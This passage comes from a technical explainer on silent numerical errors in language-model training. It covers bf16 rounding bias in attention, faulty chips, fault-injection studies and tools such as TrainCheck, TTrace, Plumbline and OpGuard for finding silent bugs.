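where $dO$, $dP$ and $dS$ are the gradients for the output, weights and scores, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. With the exact $\delta$, each token's score gradients add up to zero. Flash attention calculates $\delta$ from the stored bf16 output, so a rounding error in $O$ becomes an error in $\delta$ and shifts all of that token's score gradients.

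Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the error in $\delta$ for token $T$. The resulting error in the gradient of the query weights, which help to determine the scores, is

$$dW_{\text{exact}} - dW_{\text{bf16}} = \alpha \sum_T \varepsilon_T M_T,$$

where $M_T$ is a matrix that depends on the token and its context. If these matrices pointed in unrelated directions, the errors would tend to cancel. But Qiu and Yao found that they were very similar across tokens and training steps, so the total error was roughly one fixed matrix times the sum of the $\varepsilon_T$. Between steps 6,580 and 6,680, shortly before the failure, the running total of that sum was consistently positive. Each step was pushing the query weights the same way.

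The $\varepsilon_T$ were mostly positive because of how bf16 rounds. Softmax first subtracts the largest score in the row, so the token with that score gets a weight of exactly $e^0 = 1$ (the kernel divides by the total later). If two tokens tie for the largest score, the kernel adds their value vectors unchanged. In one of the affected positions of those vectors, nearly all the numbers were negative.

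The sum of two bf16 numbers of similar size may need one more bit than bf16 has. When that extra bit is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two bf16 numbers. The rule for ties would round about half of these sums up and half down, but the other tokens add small amounts that push the total just past halfway, so it always rounds to the more negative neighbour.

In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact total is −4.70399. The neighbouring bf16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125, so the total rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. When the extra bit is 0, rounding drops the small amounts, which gives a much smaller, positive error, so the average error is negative. The matching entries of $dO$ were also negative, so multiplying them by the errors gave positive products and made $\delta$ too large.

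Qiu and Yao tested this explanation by changing softmax only for rows with tied maximum scores. Their version subtracts a different number from the scores, which doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic but keeps every weight below 1 before the final division. With this change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, and a larger one for 100,000.

Several separate changes that remove the rounding error also remove the failure, which is strong evidence that the rounding error causes it. Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on two types of Nvidia GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910B, as expected if the error is in the computation rather than a faulty chip. The analysis covers only one model family in one number format, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

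A second case suggests the problem extends beyond that version of flash attention. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) traces a silent failure late in training to the backward pass of the newer FlashAttention-3, where rounding to bf16 breaks a conservation law that the exact gradient obeys. Repairing the forward pass cannot remove this error. Training with the paper's correction to the backward pass matches the final loss of fp32 attention, with 4.7% overhead. The paper also notes that the developers of the language model Kimi K3 keep the attention output in fp32 during training.

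### Training on faulty chips

Faulty chips cause a different kind of error, usually irregular and sometimes very large. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 nodes (servers with several chips each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy node and ran the same training program on both. Healthy nodes always produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

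The first test compared the output of every attention and feed-forward block in a 16-layer model between a faulty node and a healthy one, and overwrote the faulty node's numbers with the healthy ones each time so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors. On the worst, 2.9% of the numbers from the forward pass of attention were wrong, while on several others the share was below one in 100 million. The errors often came in bursts, and some wrong numbers were off by factors of hundreds or more.

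The effect on the complete gradient was much smaller. In a 32-layer model with the same design as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the researchers copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node after every step, so that each comparison measured the error from only one step. The difference between the two nodes' gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the healthy gradient's norm.

Both nodes then trained for 2,500 steps without any correction. The losses stayed nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. On one node, the weights matched exactly until the first error at step 450, then diverged quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most nodes, even though some made errors millions of times as often as others. So most of it probably comes from training's sensitivity to small differences, which also causes two healthy runs to drift apart if they begin one bit apart. Drift between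 two otherwise identical runs shows that an error occurred, but not that it did harm.

Training settings affect how much harm a faulty node does. When a 24-layer model was trained on each of 12 faulty nodes for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, its final loss was at most 0.17% above a healthy node's. At ten times that learning rate, five of the faulty nodes did clearly worse than the healthy one, and training diverged on one of those five. But the higher rate gave the better model on healthy hardware, so an engineer who tunes for the lowest loss may also be making the run more vulnerable to faulty hardware.

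Most of that damage began early. When the faulty nodes took over from a healthy one at step 2,000, with the same high learning rate, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above the healthy node's. Model size can also matter. One node made no errors on the 24-layer model but produced NaNs on a model with wider layers. Skipping the steps that contained NaNs didn't fix that run, because the node also produced very large non-NaN gradients.

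### How often, how large and where

Researchers can't choose when a real faulty chip makes an error, so several groups have used fault injection, which puts artificial errors into runs on healthy hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch, for a total of 7,664 complete runs.

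They judged each run by its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The healthy value was 28.54, and a run counted as unchanged if it finished within 1% of that. Depending on the format and model size, 57% to 76% of runs were unchanged. The results for the smaller model were as follows.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
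| bf16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| fp8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank fp8 as the most resilient format because its final perplexities vary least, but they don't count its crashes in that ranking. They also attribute the extra crashes in bf16 and fp8 to a narrower range of representable numbers. This can't explain the extra crashes in bf16, which has a far wider range than fp16. But fp8 has an advantage for detecting errors, because a crash is obvious.

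Errors in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference to the final perplexity in any format, while errors in 5% or more did. Even with an error at every step, the median fp16 run finished at 28.58, almost the same as a run without errors. But the worst 5% of those runs finished at about 192 or higher, so the good median is little reassurance to someone who can do only one run.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that the effect depended more clearly on how often errors occurred. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU, then restored the bits so that only that calculation was wrong. The table shows the loss of a 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps when the errors were in one sensitive kernel of the backward pass.

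| Steps with an error | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

At one error per 100 steps, the model has time to recover between errors. At one per step, it never does.

Each of these flips multiplied or divided a number by $2^{64}$. In an earlier test in the same study, which flipped each bit position in turn, only some of the exponent bits made a measurable difference. In bf16, the smallest flip that did so changes a number by a factor of 256. Flipping the largest fraction bit, which changes a number by 25% to 50%, had no noticeable effect. The rounding error in Qiu and Yao's example is only about 0.3% of the number, yet errors of that sort ruined their run because they were consistently in the same direction. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do unless one also knows how consistent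 it is.

The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. In Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while errors in the backward pass sometimes raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$. Gradient clipping, which scales a large gradient down to a fixed norm, contains much of this damage. But if the norm is infinite, the scale factor is 1 divided by infinity, which is zero, so the program discards the whole gradient and the optimizer updates the weights using only its averages from earlier steps. In a large cluster, one faulty GPU could therefore waste all the other GPUs' work for that step. The result can be worse without clipping, because AdamW's average of the squared gradient can become infinite. AdamW divides by the square root of this average, so the affected weights stop learning.

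Tyagi and colleagues found the forward pass more vulnerable than Altenbernd and colleagues did. Errors in forward outputs, and in the gradients that one layer passes to the next, caused the most crashes. Errors in the weight gradients had little effect, partly because the program averages those gradients over all 16 GPUs, which cuts one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU, so their runs had no such averaging. The two groups also corrupted different amounts of data, which may explain their different results for the forward pass.

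Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, looked more closely at where errors enter. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and, in 1% of steps, flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at a chosen point in one layer. They compared both the largest jump in the loss and the difference that remained at the end with the variation between healthy runs.

The effect of an error in the forward pass depended on which of attention's three inputs it corrupted. Each token has a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another's key determine the score between them, and the value is the information that attention passes on. Errors in the values made the loss jump, but training mostly recovered in later steps. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Softmax hides much of their immediate effect because the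 attention weights still add up to 1, but the model attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result. In the backward pass, the error's location mattered much less, and most errors left a large difference.

### Repairing a step

If a chip makes an error only occasionally, the program can repair the damage by running the step again. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that watches how far the optimizer moves the weights. Let $R_t$ be the root mean square of the update at step $t$, taken for whichever group of weights moves most. The detector raises an alarm if

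$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during the early part of training, $\Delta G_t$ is the increase in the gradient norm since the last step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. A rising gradient norm therefore makes an alarm more likely.

They trained three models for 10,000 steps, with a burst of errors about once every 100 steps.

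| Parameters | Healthy loss | With errors | With errors and recomputed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the repair, the models ended up where healthy ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each burst set training back about 30 to 40 steps. Checking for errors added about 1% to the running time. Xia and colleagues measured a much larger increase, 11% to 12%, when they ran this method on their own models, and the method repaired only part of the damage.

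The paper's defence, TrainSDC, computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks whether the numbers on one GPU grow unusually compared with those on the others. If either check raises an alarm, the program repeats the step. TrainSDC added 1.65% to the running time of Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% to that of Qwen3-0.6B.

TrainSDC multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by $2^{15}$ afterwards. This leaves the exact gradient unchanged but makes the intermediate values larger. In a very small number, several of the important exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of them to 1 makes the number enormous. In a larger number, more of these bits are already 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink the number, which does less harm.

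When ten numbers at a time were wrong, an unprotected Llama model finished with a loss 0.017 above the healthy run's. TrainSDC removed practically all of that difference, and the scaling alone reduced it to 0.0003. When 100,000 numbers at a time were wrong, unprotected training broke down, while the protected run finished only 0.0006 above the healthy one. The alarms caught only 71% of the forward errors on Llama and 63% on Qwen, so much of TrainSDC's success comes from making errors less harmful rather than finding them.

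Both groups switched off the artificial errors while the program repeated a step. This is a reasonable way to simulate a brief hardware fault, but a deterministic bug in the code would produce the same wrong result again.

### What the loss curve shows

Sudden, large errors are easy to see in a loss curve because the loss jumps, rises steadily or becomes NaN. Healthy runs also have spikes, so a jump doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the chips or the code.

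A steady loss of quality is much harder to see. Altenbernd and colleagues could tell that a final loss of 3.61 was too high only because they had also trained a healthy 60-million-parameter model, which reached 3.50. The errors they studied began and ended abruptly, which left bumps in the loss curve. A bug present from the first step may leave a smooth curve that is slightly too high throughout, and a company training its largest model so far has no correct run to compare it with.

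The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide an error that affects only a few. If a bug raises the loss by 1 on one token in 1,000, the average rises by 0.001. The 60-million-parameter model's loss after 1,000 steps varied by about 0.006 between healthy runs with different random seeds, so that rise would be too small to detect, even if all the affected tokens came from the same programming language.

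The loss curve can also look normal before a run fails, as it did in Qiu and Yao's run while damage was building up inside one layer. To save time, they identified failing set-ups by a different statistic, spectral alignment, instead of waiting for each loss to explode. Measurements inside the model can therefore give some warning, but an engineer has to know which ones to watch.

### From faulty chips to faulty code

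The hardware experiments most similar to a permanent bug have an error at every step. Their results range from almost no effect in the median LLM-PRISM run to a ruined model in Altenbernd and colleagues' test, and neither result is a good prediction of what a typical bug would do.

Tyagi and colleagues' results probably understate the harm from a biased bug, for two reasons. First, averaging gradients over many GPUs dilutes the error from one faulty chip, but not a bug that every GPU shares. Second, a bug affects the same operation each time, whereas their program picked a layer and a stage of the calculation at random for each error. This spreads the damage over many weights and makes it less likely to build up in one direction.

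They may overstate the harm from other bugs. If a kernel puts a small constant in the wrong place in a normalisation formula, and the backward pass correctly differentiates that wrong formula, the model is training with a slightly different design. It may do just as well, because its weights adapt to the formula in use. Problems could appear later if someone runs the trained model with a correct kernel, which wouldn't match the one used in training.

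A mismatch between the forward and backward passes is more dangerous during training. At every step, the optimizer then updates the parameters using the gradient of a different function from the one the model computes. The failure Qiu and Yao describe was of this type, because the backward pass used a rounded output that no longer agreed with the attention weights.

None of these experiments tested the question directly, which would mean putting typical kernel bugs, such as a bf16 running sum or a padding fault, into complete training runs and comparing the finished models with ones trained without the bugs.

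### Effects on the finished model

Some of the hardware studies tested what the finished models could do. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks, using both healthy and faulty nodes. Accuracy was usually about the same, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. On the mathematics task, up to 42% of the answers from models trained on faulty nodes differed from those of the model trained on a healthy node. Training on a healthy node with the data in a different order changed 57% of the answers.

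On the science task, one faulty node changed 21.5% of the answers, while a new data order changed 14.6%. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the faults changed no more answers than a new data order does. However, with only one alternative order for comparison, the difference could be due to chance.

One node obviously damaged its model, which scored zero on two of the six tasks and normally on the other four. On at least one of the failed tasks, the loss spiked near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. Two other nodes had spikes earlier in training on the same task, and their models finished with normal scores.

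Tyagi and colleagues tested their larger GPT-2 models on predicting missing words in children's books and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Some models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower than healthy ones on both tests. This is the most direct evidence that an error can reduce a model's abilities without showing in its loss. The evidence would be more convincing if they had compared these differences with the normal variation between healthy runs, because even healthy models this small do poorly on such tests and their scores can easily shift.

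Xia and colleagues compared predictions instead of test scores. After errors in ten numbers at a time, the unprotected Llama model's most likely next token matched the healthy model's in 94.2% of positions, versus 99.1% for the protected model. The unprotected model's perplexity was also about 4 points higher, which suggests its predictions were worse and not just different.

All these tests measure accuracy or prediction. None of the studies examined whether a numerical error changes how a model behaves, for example whether it still refuses dangerous requests or answers honestly. Most of the models were too small, or had too little training, for such a test to be very informative.

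## How are silent bugs found in training code?

In 2022, Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. For ten days, copies of the same weights diverged on different GPUs while the loss curve looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the divergence to a bug in the training framework DeepSpeed.

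The program split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of each normalisation layer on every GPU. These copies should stay identical, because each GPU should apply the same update. But DeepSpeed's optimizer clipped the gradients of these layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates. The loss stayed normal, probably because the other weights on each GPU adapted to the local copy. A finished model has only one copy of each normalisation layer, however, and merging copies that differ makes the model worse. In a small reproduction, merging them raised the loss on test text by 2.74% after 2,000 steps and by 4.67% after 4,000. The BLOOM developers noticed the problem only while investigating another one, and they needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage.

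*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that was just as hard to find. A monitoring alert went off more than 3,000 steps into a training run on about a thousand GPUs. Experts spent five days repeating the run, switching features off and swapping kernels, but made no progress.

The cause was a race condition that had been in PyTorch for seven years. It was in a kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The program used this kernel only when processing at most 3,072 tokens, and the race corrupted only a few rows of the table, for rare combinations of tokens. The next forward pass read the damaged rows and spread the error to other GPUs. The loss matched that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081.

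### How common these bugs are

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% of which gave wrong results without a crash. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which split models across GPUs. Wrong output from a program that otherwise ran normally was one of the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and build failures. Not all of these errors are numerical. In one, a data loader kept supplying the same prompts.

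Only nine of the 308 bugs come from Megatron-LM, perhaps because Yu and colleagues counted only reports that developers had labelled as bugs and linked to a fix. The TrainVerify researchers found nearly three times as many just in the way Megatron-LM splits models. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied 849 problems that users reported with the same three frameworks. They attribute 11.6% of the problems in training and evaluation to numerical or algorithmic causes and 11.1% to faulty code or kernels. But they excluded problems that developers fixed by changing the framework itself, so their figures are little help in judging how common bugs like BLOOM's are.

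Silent bugs can arise almost anywhere in the software. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%.

These counts leave out bugs that nobody noticed. Wen and colleagues searched for bugs directly with Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training code. In September and October 2026, they tested five newly released models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Established models probably have fewer problems, because new ones contain types of layers that few people have trained.

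Once engineers know the cause, the repair is often easy. Nearly half of the fixes that Yu and colleagues studied changed ten lines or fewer. Finding the cause is harder because, as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) notes, there is no universal standard for telling a correct result from a silently wrong one. Every detection method therefore has to rely on some reference, such as rules taken from earlier runs, a simpler program or a second run.

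### Learning rules from correct runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, which checks a training run against invariants. For example, the invariant that all copies of an unsplit layer must be equal would have caught the BLOOM bug. Writing invariants by hand would take constant work because frameworks change quickly, so TrainCheck learns them from programs that people believe are correct, such as official tutorials.

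TrainCheck first runs these programs and records the functions they call, the arguments they pass, and the changes to the model and optimizer. For each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights), it stores only a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Equal tensors have the same hash, so the tool can check equality without storing billions of numbers.

It then fills in five general templates with details from the recordings. One template requires two values to be equal. A second requires one event to happen during another, such as a weight update during an optimizer step. A third requires certain functions to run in a certain order, and the other two restrict a function's arguments and outputs.

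Most rules hold only in some circumstances. The rule that weights must be equal on different GPUs is false for every layer that the program splits. In the recordings for the BLOOM example, it held once for every 38 times it failed, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck looks for a condition that is true whenever the rule holds and false whenever it fails. The condition it found for this rule is that the weights belong to different GPUs in a group and are labeled as not split. If TrainCheck finds no such condition, it discards the rule.

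During the real training run, TrainCheck records only the data needed to check its chosen rules and reports any violation. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, gradient clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. It had learned the violated rule from a run on two GPUs with a different optimizer.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the cause. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found only two, and in both the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a bug that ended a run early by miscalculating the number of steps, and another that corrupted a saved copy of the model. Both involved variables it doesn't track.

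The tool also found six previously unknown bugs behind unresolved user reports. In one, a user set up the optimizer before another part of the program replaced the model's weights. The optimizer still held the old weights, so the model didn't learn.

On 63 programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. Poorly matched examples lead to more false alarms. For the optimizer bug, TrainCheck learned its rules from a small model for graph data, and 48 of the 100 violations it reported were irrelevant. Of these, 26 were reported because a language model had not called ReLU.

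Checking 100 rules usually added less than 2% to the running time, but up to 60% on toy programs. Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so someone has to decide which to use. The examples also have to use the features where errors can occur. With rules learned from two similar programs, TrainCheck caught an average of 82% of the 18 errors, compared with 76% for five randomly chosen tutorials. One of the errors involved a feature that only one of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials used.

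TrainCheck is a poor tool for finding numerical errors inside kernels. It examines only Python code, and a hash can't show whether a number is slightly too large. Suppose a kernel that computes a mean keeps its running sum in bf16. The program calls it at the right time, its output has the right shape and format, and every GPU gets the same wrong answer, so none of the learned rules would fail. TrainCheck also interferes with PyTorch's compiler, so it can't examine the optimised code the compiler produces. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls deep-learning compilers critical but understudied.

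*Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a related check that does use numerical values, comparing the loss, gradient norm and gradient direction across GPUs. This can reveal a GPU whose values differ from the others, but not a kernel bug that affects all of them equally.

### Comparing a run with a simpler program

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a program that runs on many GPUs with a version of the same model on one GPU. The single-GPU version doesn't have to communicate between GPUs or split layers, so it has fewer places for bugs. TTrace runs the actual code, whereas TrainVerify checks only the plan.

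The user adds fewer than ten lines of code and specifies how the program should split each tensor. TTrace gives both versions the same starting weights and data and runs one training step. It records the inputs and outputs of each module (a part of the model such as an attention layer), the gradients and the updated weights. It then joins the pieces from different GPUs into full tensors. If two GPUs hold different values for data they should share, this step already reveals the bug.

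For each full tensor $B$ and its single-GPU counterpart $A$, the tool computes the relative difference

$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is calculated in the same way as the gradient norm. To allow for rounding, TTrace needs a threshold for every tensor. To find one, it runs the single-GPU version again with its inputs randomly changed by about machine epsilon. The changes imitate rounding errors, and the difference between the two single-GPU runs shows how much such errors grow by the time they reach each layer.

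This works if no layer greatly magnifies a small change in its input. Under that assumption, the expected relative rounding error after $L$ layers grows roughly in proportion to $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is machine epsilon. For the gradient of the weights in layer $l$, the bound is proportional to

$$C^{\,L+1-l}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ limits how much the backward pass can magnify an error in each layer. If $C$ is 1.01, 128 layers magnify an error by at most a factor of about 3.6. If $C$ is 1.1, the factor is about 200,000, and the threshold could become too loose to be useful. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that language-model layers are likely to be well behaved when their weights are newly initialised. Their measurements on models of up to 128 layers also showed errors growing only gradually.

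When TTrace finds a difference, it can feed identical inputs to every module in both versions. This prevents an error in one module from spreading to the next, so only the faulty module's outputs still differ.

TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, and found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. One of the known bugs selected the wrong entries from the embedding table when the program split that table across GPUs. The bug took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to change the loss by 3%, while TTrace found it in 54 seconds.

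Jiang, Fu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but they show that the errors in a correct program running on several GPUs stayed close to the estimated rounding error. The two bugs they plot barely changed the loss, yet produced differences of around 100 times machine epsilon, which in bf16 is tens of percent of the tensor's magnitude. The rounding bias that ruined Qiu and Yao's run would be much harder to detect this way, because each error is no larger than ordinary rounding.

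Zhou and colleagues tested TTrace on 20 difficult bugs from ByteDance, and it flagged 11. Only four of the 20 programs could run on a single GPU to produce a reference, so they supplied a different reference for the other 16. The bugs TTrace missed were mostly very small errors and races. It would also miss a bug that first appears at step 3,080, because it checks only a single step. If the single-GPU version uses the same faulty kernel as the full program, their outputs will agree and TTrace won't flag the bug.

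Plumbline avoids some of these limits. Its reference is usually the model's own published code, running in fp32 on an ordinary processor, so it shares no GPU kernels with the training framework. To keep the test small, Plumbline uses only the first few layers, including at least one of every type, with their real trained weights. It calculates the same kind of relative difference, $s$, for the gradients of each component, and reports a fault if

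$$s > 4\max(F_1, F_2).$$

$F_1$ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged training program, and $F_2$ is the difference between the reference's bf16 and fp32 results. If the larger of the two differences is 2%, a bug has to change the gradient by more than 8% to raise an alarm. This margin guards against false alarms, but small, persistent errors go undetected.

Plumbline repeats this comparison for each setting the framework is supposed to support, because a layer may use a different kernel when a setting or the length of the text changes. It also checks the steps around training. For example, it fills every weight with NaN before loading a saved model, so any weight that fails to load is obvious.

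A bug in the published code can still go undetected if the training framework runs that same code. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) looks for shared bugs by comparing whole training runs from separately written implementations. Comparing the original pair missed some faults, which were found by adding implementations that differed in something the pair had in common.

### Finding the first different bit

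OpGuard, a tool Zhou and colleagues built for ByteDance, looks for the first point where two runs stop matching bit for bit, rather than using a tolerance.

To use OpGuard, an engineer chooses a suspect run and a run to compare it with. OpGuard runs both programs for a few steps to find operations they share, such as a normalisation or an attention layer. It holds the sources of harmless variation constant, then runs both programs again from the same saved state and records a fingerprint of each operation's input and output tensors. Finally, it matches the two records, allowing for operations that one program combined or ran in a different order. The engineer starts looking for the bug at the earliest mismatch.

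To compute a fingerprint, OpGuard divides a tensor's data into 32-bit blocks $b_1$ to $b_N$ and calculates

$$b_1 \oplus b_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus b_N.$$

The operation $\oplus$, called XOR, gives 1 in each position where an odd number of the blocks have a 1. With four-bit blocks, for example, 0101 ⊕ 0011 = 0110. Flipping any single bit changes the result, even if it barely changes the number. Random damage has about a one in four billion chance of leaving the fingerprint unchanged. However, swapping two rows never changes the fingerprint, and two identical changes in matching positions cancel out.

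ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 cases, and each time the first mismatch was in the faulty operation or the next one to use its output. The run they chose for comparison determined what they had to trust.

| Compared with | Cases | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| A second run of the same program | 9 | The race in the embedding kernel |
| The same program with a setting changed | 5 | A missing step when recomputing results for long texts |
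| A different framework | 4 | A padding entry that should have been zero |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | A kernel that wrongly assumed how its input was arranged in memory |

Running the same program twice and comparing the results can expose a race or an intermittent hardware fault, even if no correct version exists. To find a bug that produces the same wrong bits every time, the engineer needs to compare against another program or setting that doesn't have the bug.

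In 14 of the 20 cases, the mismatch appeared within the first two steps, so a short test could have caught the bug before a long run. In the other six, it appeared between steps 35 and 4,955. Four of those six were races or similar timing errors, and the other two came from faulty chips.

Exact comparison helped OpGuard locate bugs. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls on harmless variation and instead accepted differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard found the exact location in 7 of the 20 cases. With a limit of 0.00001, it found 10. Replacing the XOR fingerprint in the full version with a simple sum reduced the number to 14, because a sum can miss a one-bit change.

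In 11 cases with good records, engineers took four hours to 14 days to find the cause by hand, compared with an estimated 5 to 30 minutes using OpGuard. The OpGuard estimates include only the time spent inspecting the results, not the time and GPUs needed to rerun the programs.

Recording fingerprints for every operation makes a run take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. The usual mode takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long because it skips operations that engineers consider reliable, such as matrix multiplication. Skipping matrix multiplication makes less sense if an AI system has just rewritten its kernel.

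When engineers first apply OpGuard to a new model or type of chip, they typically see 2 to 10 harmless mismatches, such as differences in unused memory. Each takes two or three minutes to identify and one line of code to filter out. Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms in the 20 cases once these mismatches were filtered out. That result depends on what counts as a false alarm, because at least three of the cases were caused by a different order of additions or a different point of rounding, where neither program was necessarily wrong.

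The rerun also has to reproduce the error. In one incident, a fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a test on 512, because the smaller test left out the faulty machine. OpGuard was also inconclusive on 2 of 10 bugs from open-source projects. In one of them, a mistake in preparing the data gave the two models different inputs from the start.

### When two programs can match exactly

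Bitwise comparison of two programs that implement the same formula works only if they start with the same weights, read the same data in the same order, and draw the same random numbers. They must also round at the same points and do every sum in an order that gives the same bits. The comparison must use tensors that both programs produce, because a faster program may never store some intermediate results.

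Many different programs can meet these conditions. Zhou and colleagues matched runs from frameworks that differed by more than 10,000 lines of code.

| Difference between the runs | Can they match bit for bit? |
|---|---|
| Different framework | Yes, if the arithmetic is the same |
| Operations combined or overlapped with communication | Yes, if each sum keeps its order |
| Forward results recomputed instead of stored | Yes |
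| Gradients added across GPUs in a different order | Generally no |
| Layers split across a different number of GPUs | Only if each GPU simulates the unsplit calculation |
| Different GPU model or version of the matrix-multiplication library | Not reliably |
| New kernel that reorders a sum | Generally no |

Making the runs comparable can hide the bug. To keep the order of additions the same, OpGuard selects deterministic versions of some kernels, so a fault in the faster version used for normal training may not show up. Simulating unsplit layers can also hide bugs, because the simulation replaces the modules that normally divide the work and so can't test their arithmetic.

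OpGuard also does not control thread timing, and it treats any resulting difference as a bug. This lets it find races, but it also flags kernels that use harmless atomic adds. A company using the method has to require kernels that produce bitwise identical results on every run, even where a small variation would do no damage.

The last row of the table describes the main obstacle to using bitwise comparison on AI-written kernels. The new kernel's output will differ from the old one's whether or not the new kernel is correct, and nearly every result computed after it will differ too.

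Engineers can get around this by testing the new kernel separately. They can give the old and new kernels the same inputs and check that the outputs agree within a calculated tolerance, such as Shi's. They can then run the whole program with the new kernel but replace its output with the old kernel's, so the rest of the program can still match bit for bit. TTrace overwrites tensors in a similar way to locate bugs. None of these papers tests the full combination on AI-written kernels, and this approach would still miss any error within the tolerance.

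Another option is to write a slow reference that adds the numbers in the same order as the new kernel. Their outputs should then match bit for bit, so even a tiny difference would need an explanation. But the reference would also have to copy the chip's internal rounding, which is difficult for matrix-multiplication circuits that keep fewer bits than programmers expect. The reference could also copy a mistake from the kernel, such as keeping a running sum in bf16.

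## How do operators find faulty chips by testing the fleet?

Two of the 20 cases that ByteDance's engineers traced with OpGuard came from faulty chips rather than the code. Companies with large data centres had encountered such chips years earlier. Meta noticed frequent failures in its fleet in 2016, Google did at about the same time, and both published accounts of silent data corruption (SDC) in 2021. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at Meta in which a processor computed $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156.24, causing a database to lose rows.

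Operators now look for faulty chips by repeatedly running calculations with known answers on every machine and by searching crash records for machines that fail in suspicious patterns.

### How common faulty chips are

Dixit and colleagues put the rate at about one device in a thousand. Earlier researchers focused on cosmic rays, which occasionally flip a bit in a healthy chip, and assumed about one fault per million devices.

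Google's estimate is almost the same as Meta's. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million cause SDC. About 5,000 per million have a manufacturing defect that the maker's tests missed, while the industry expects no more than 100 to 500. On 11 of Google's computing platforms, the SDC rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Alibaba found 361 faulty processors per million, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*.

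The differences may come from the testing as much as from the chips. Mitra and colleagues treat their platform figures as lower bounds, because a platform with immature tests will appear to have few faulty chips.

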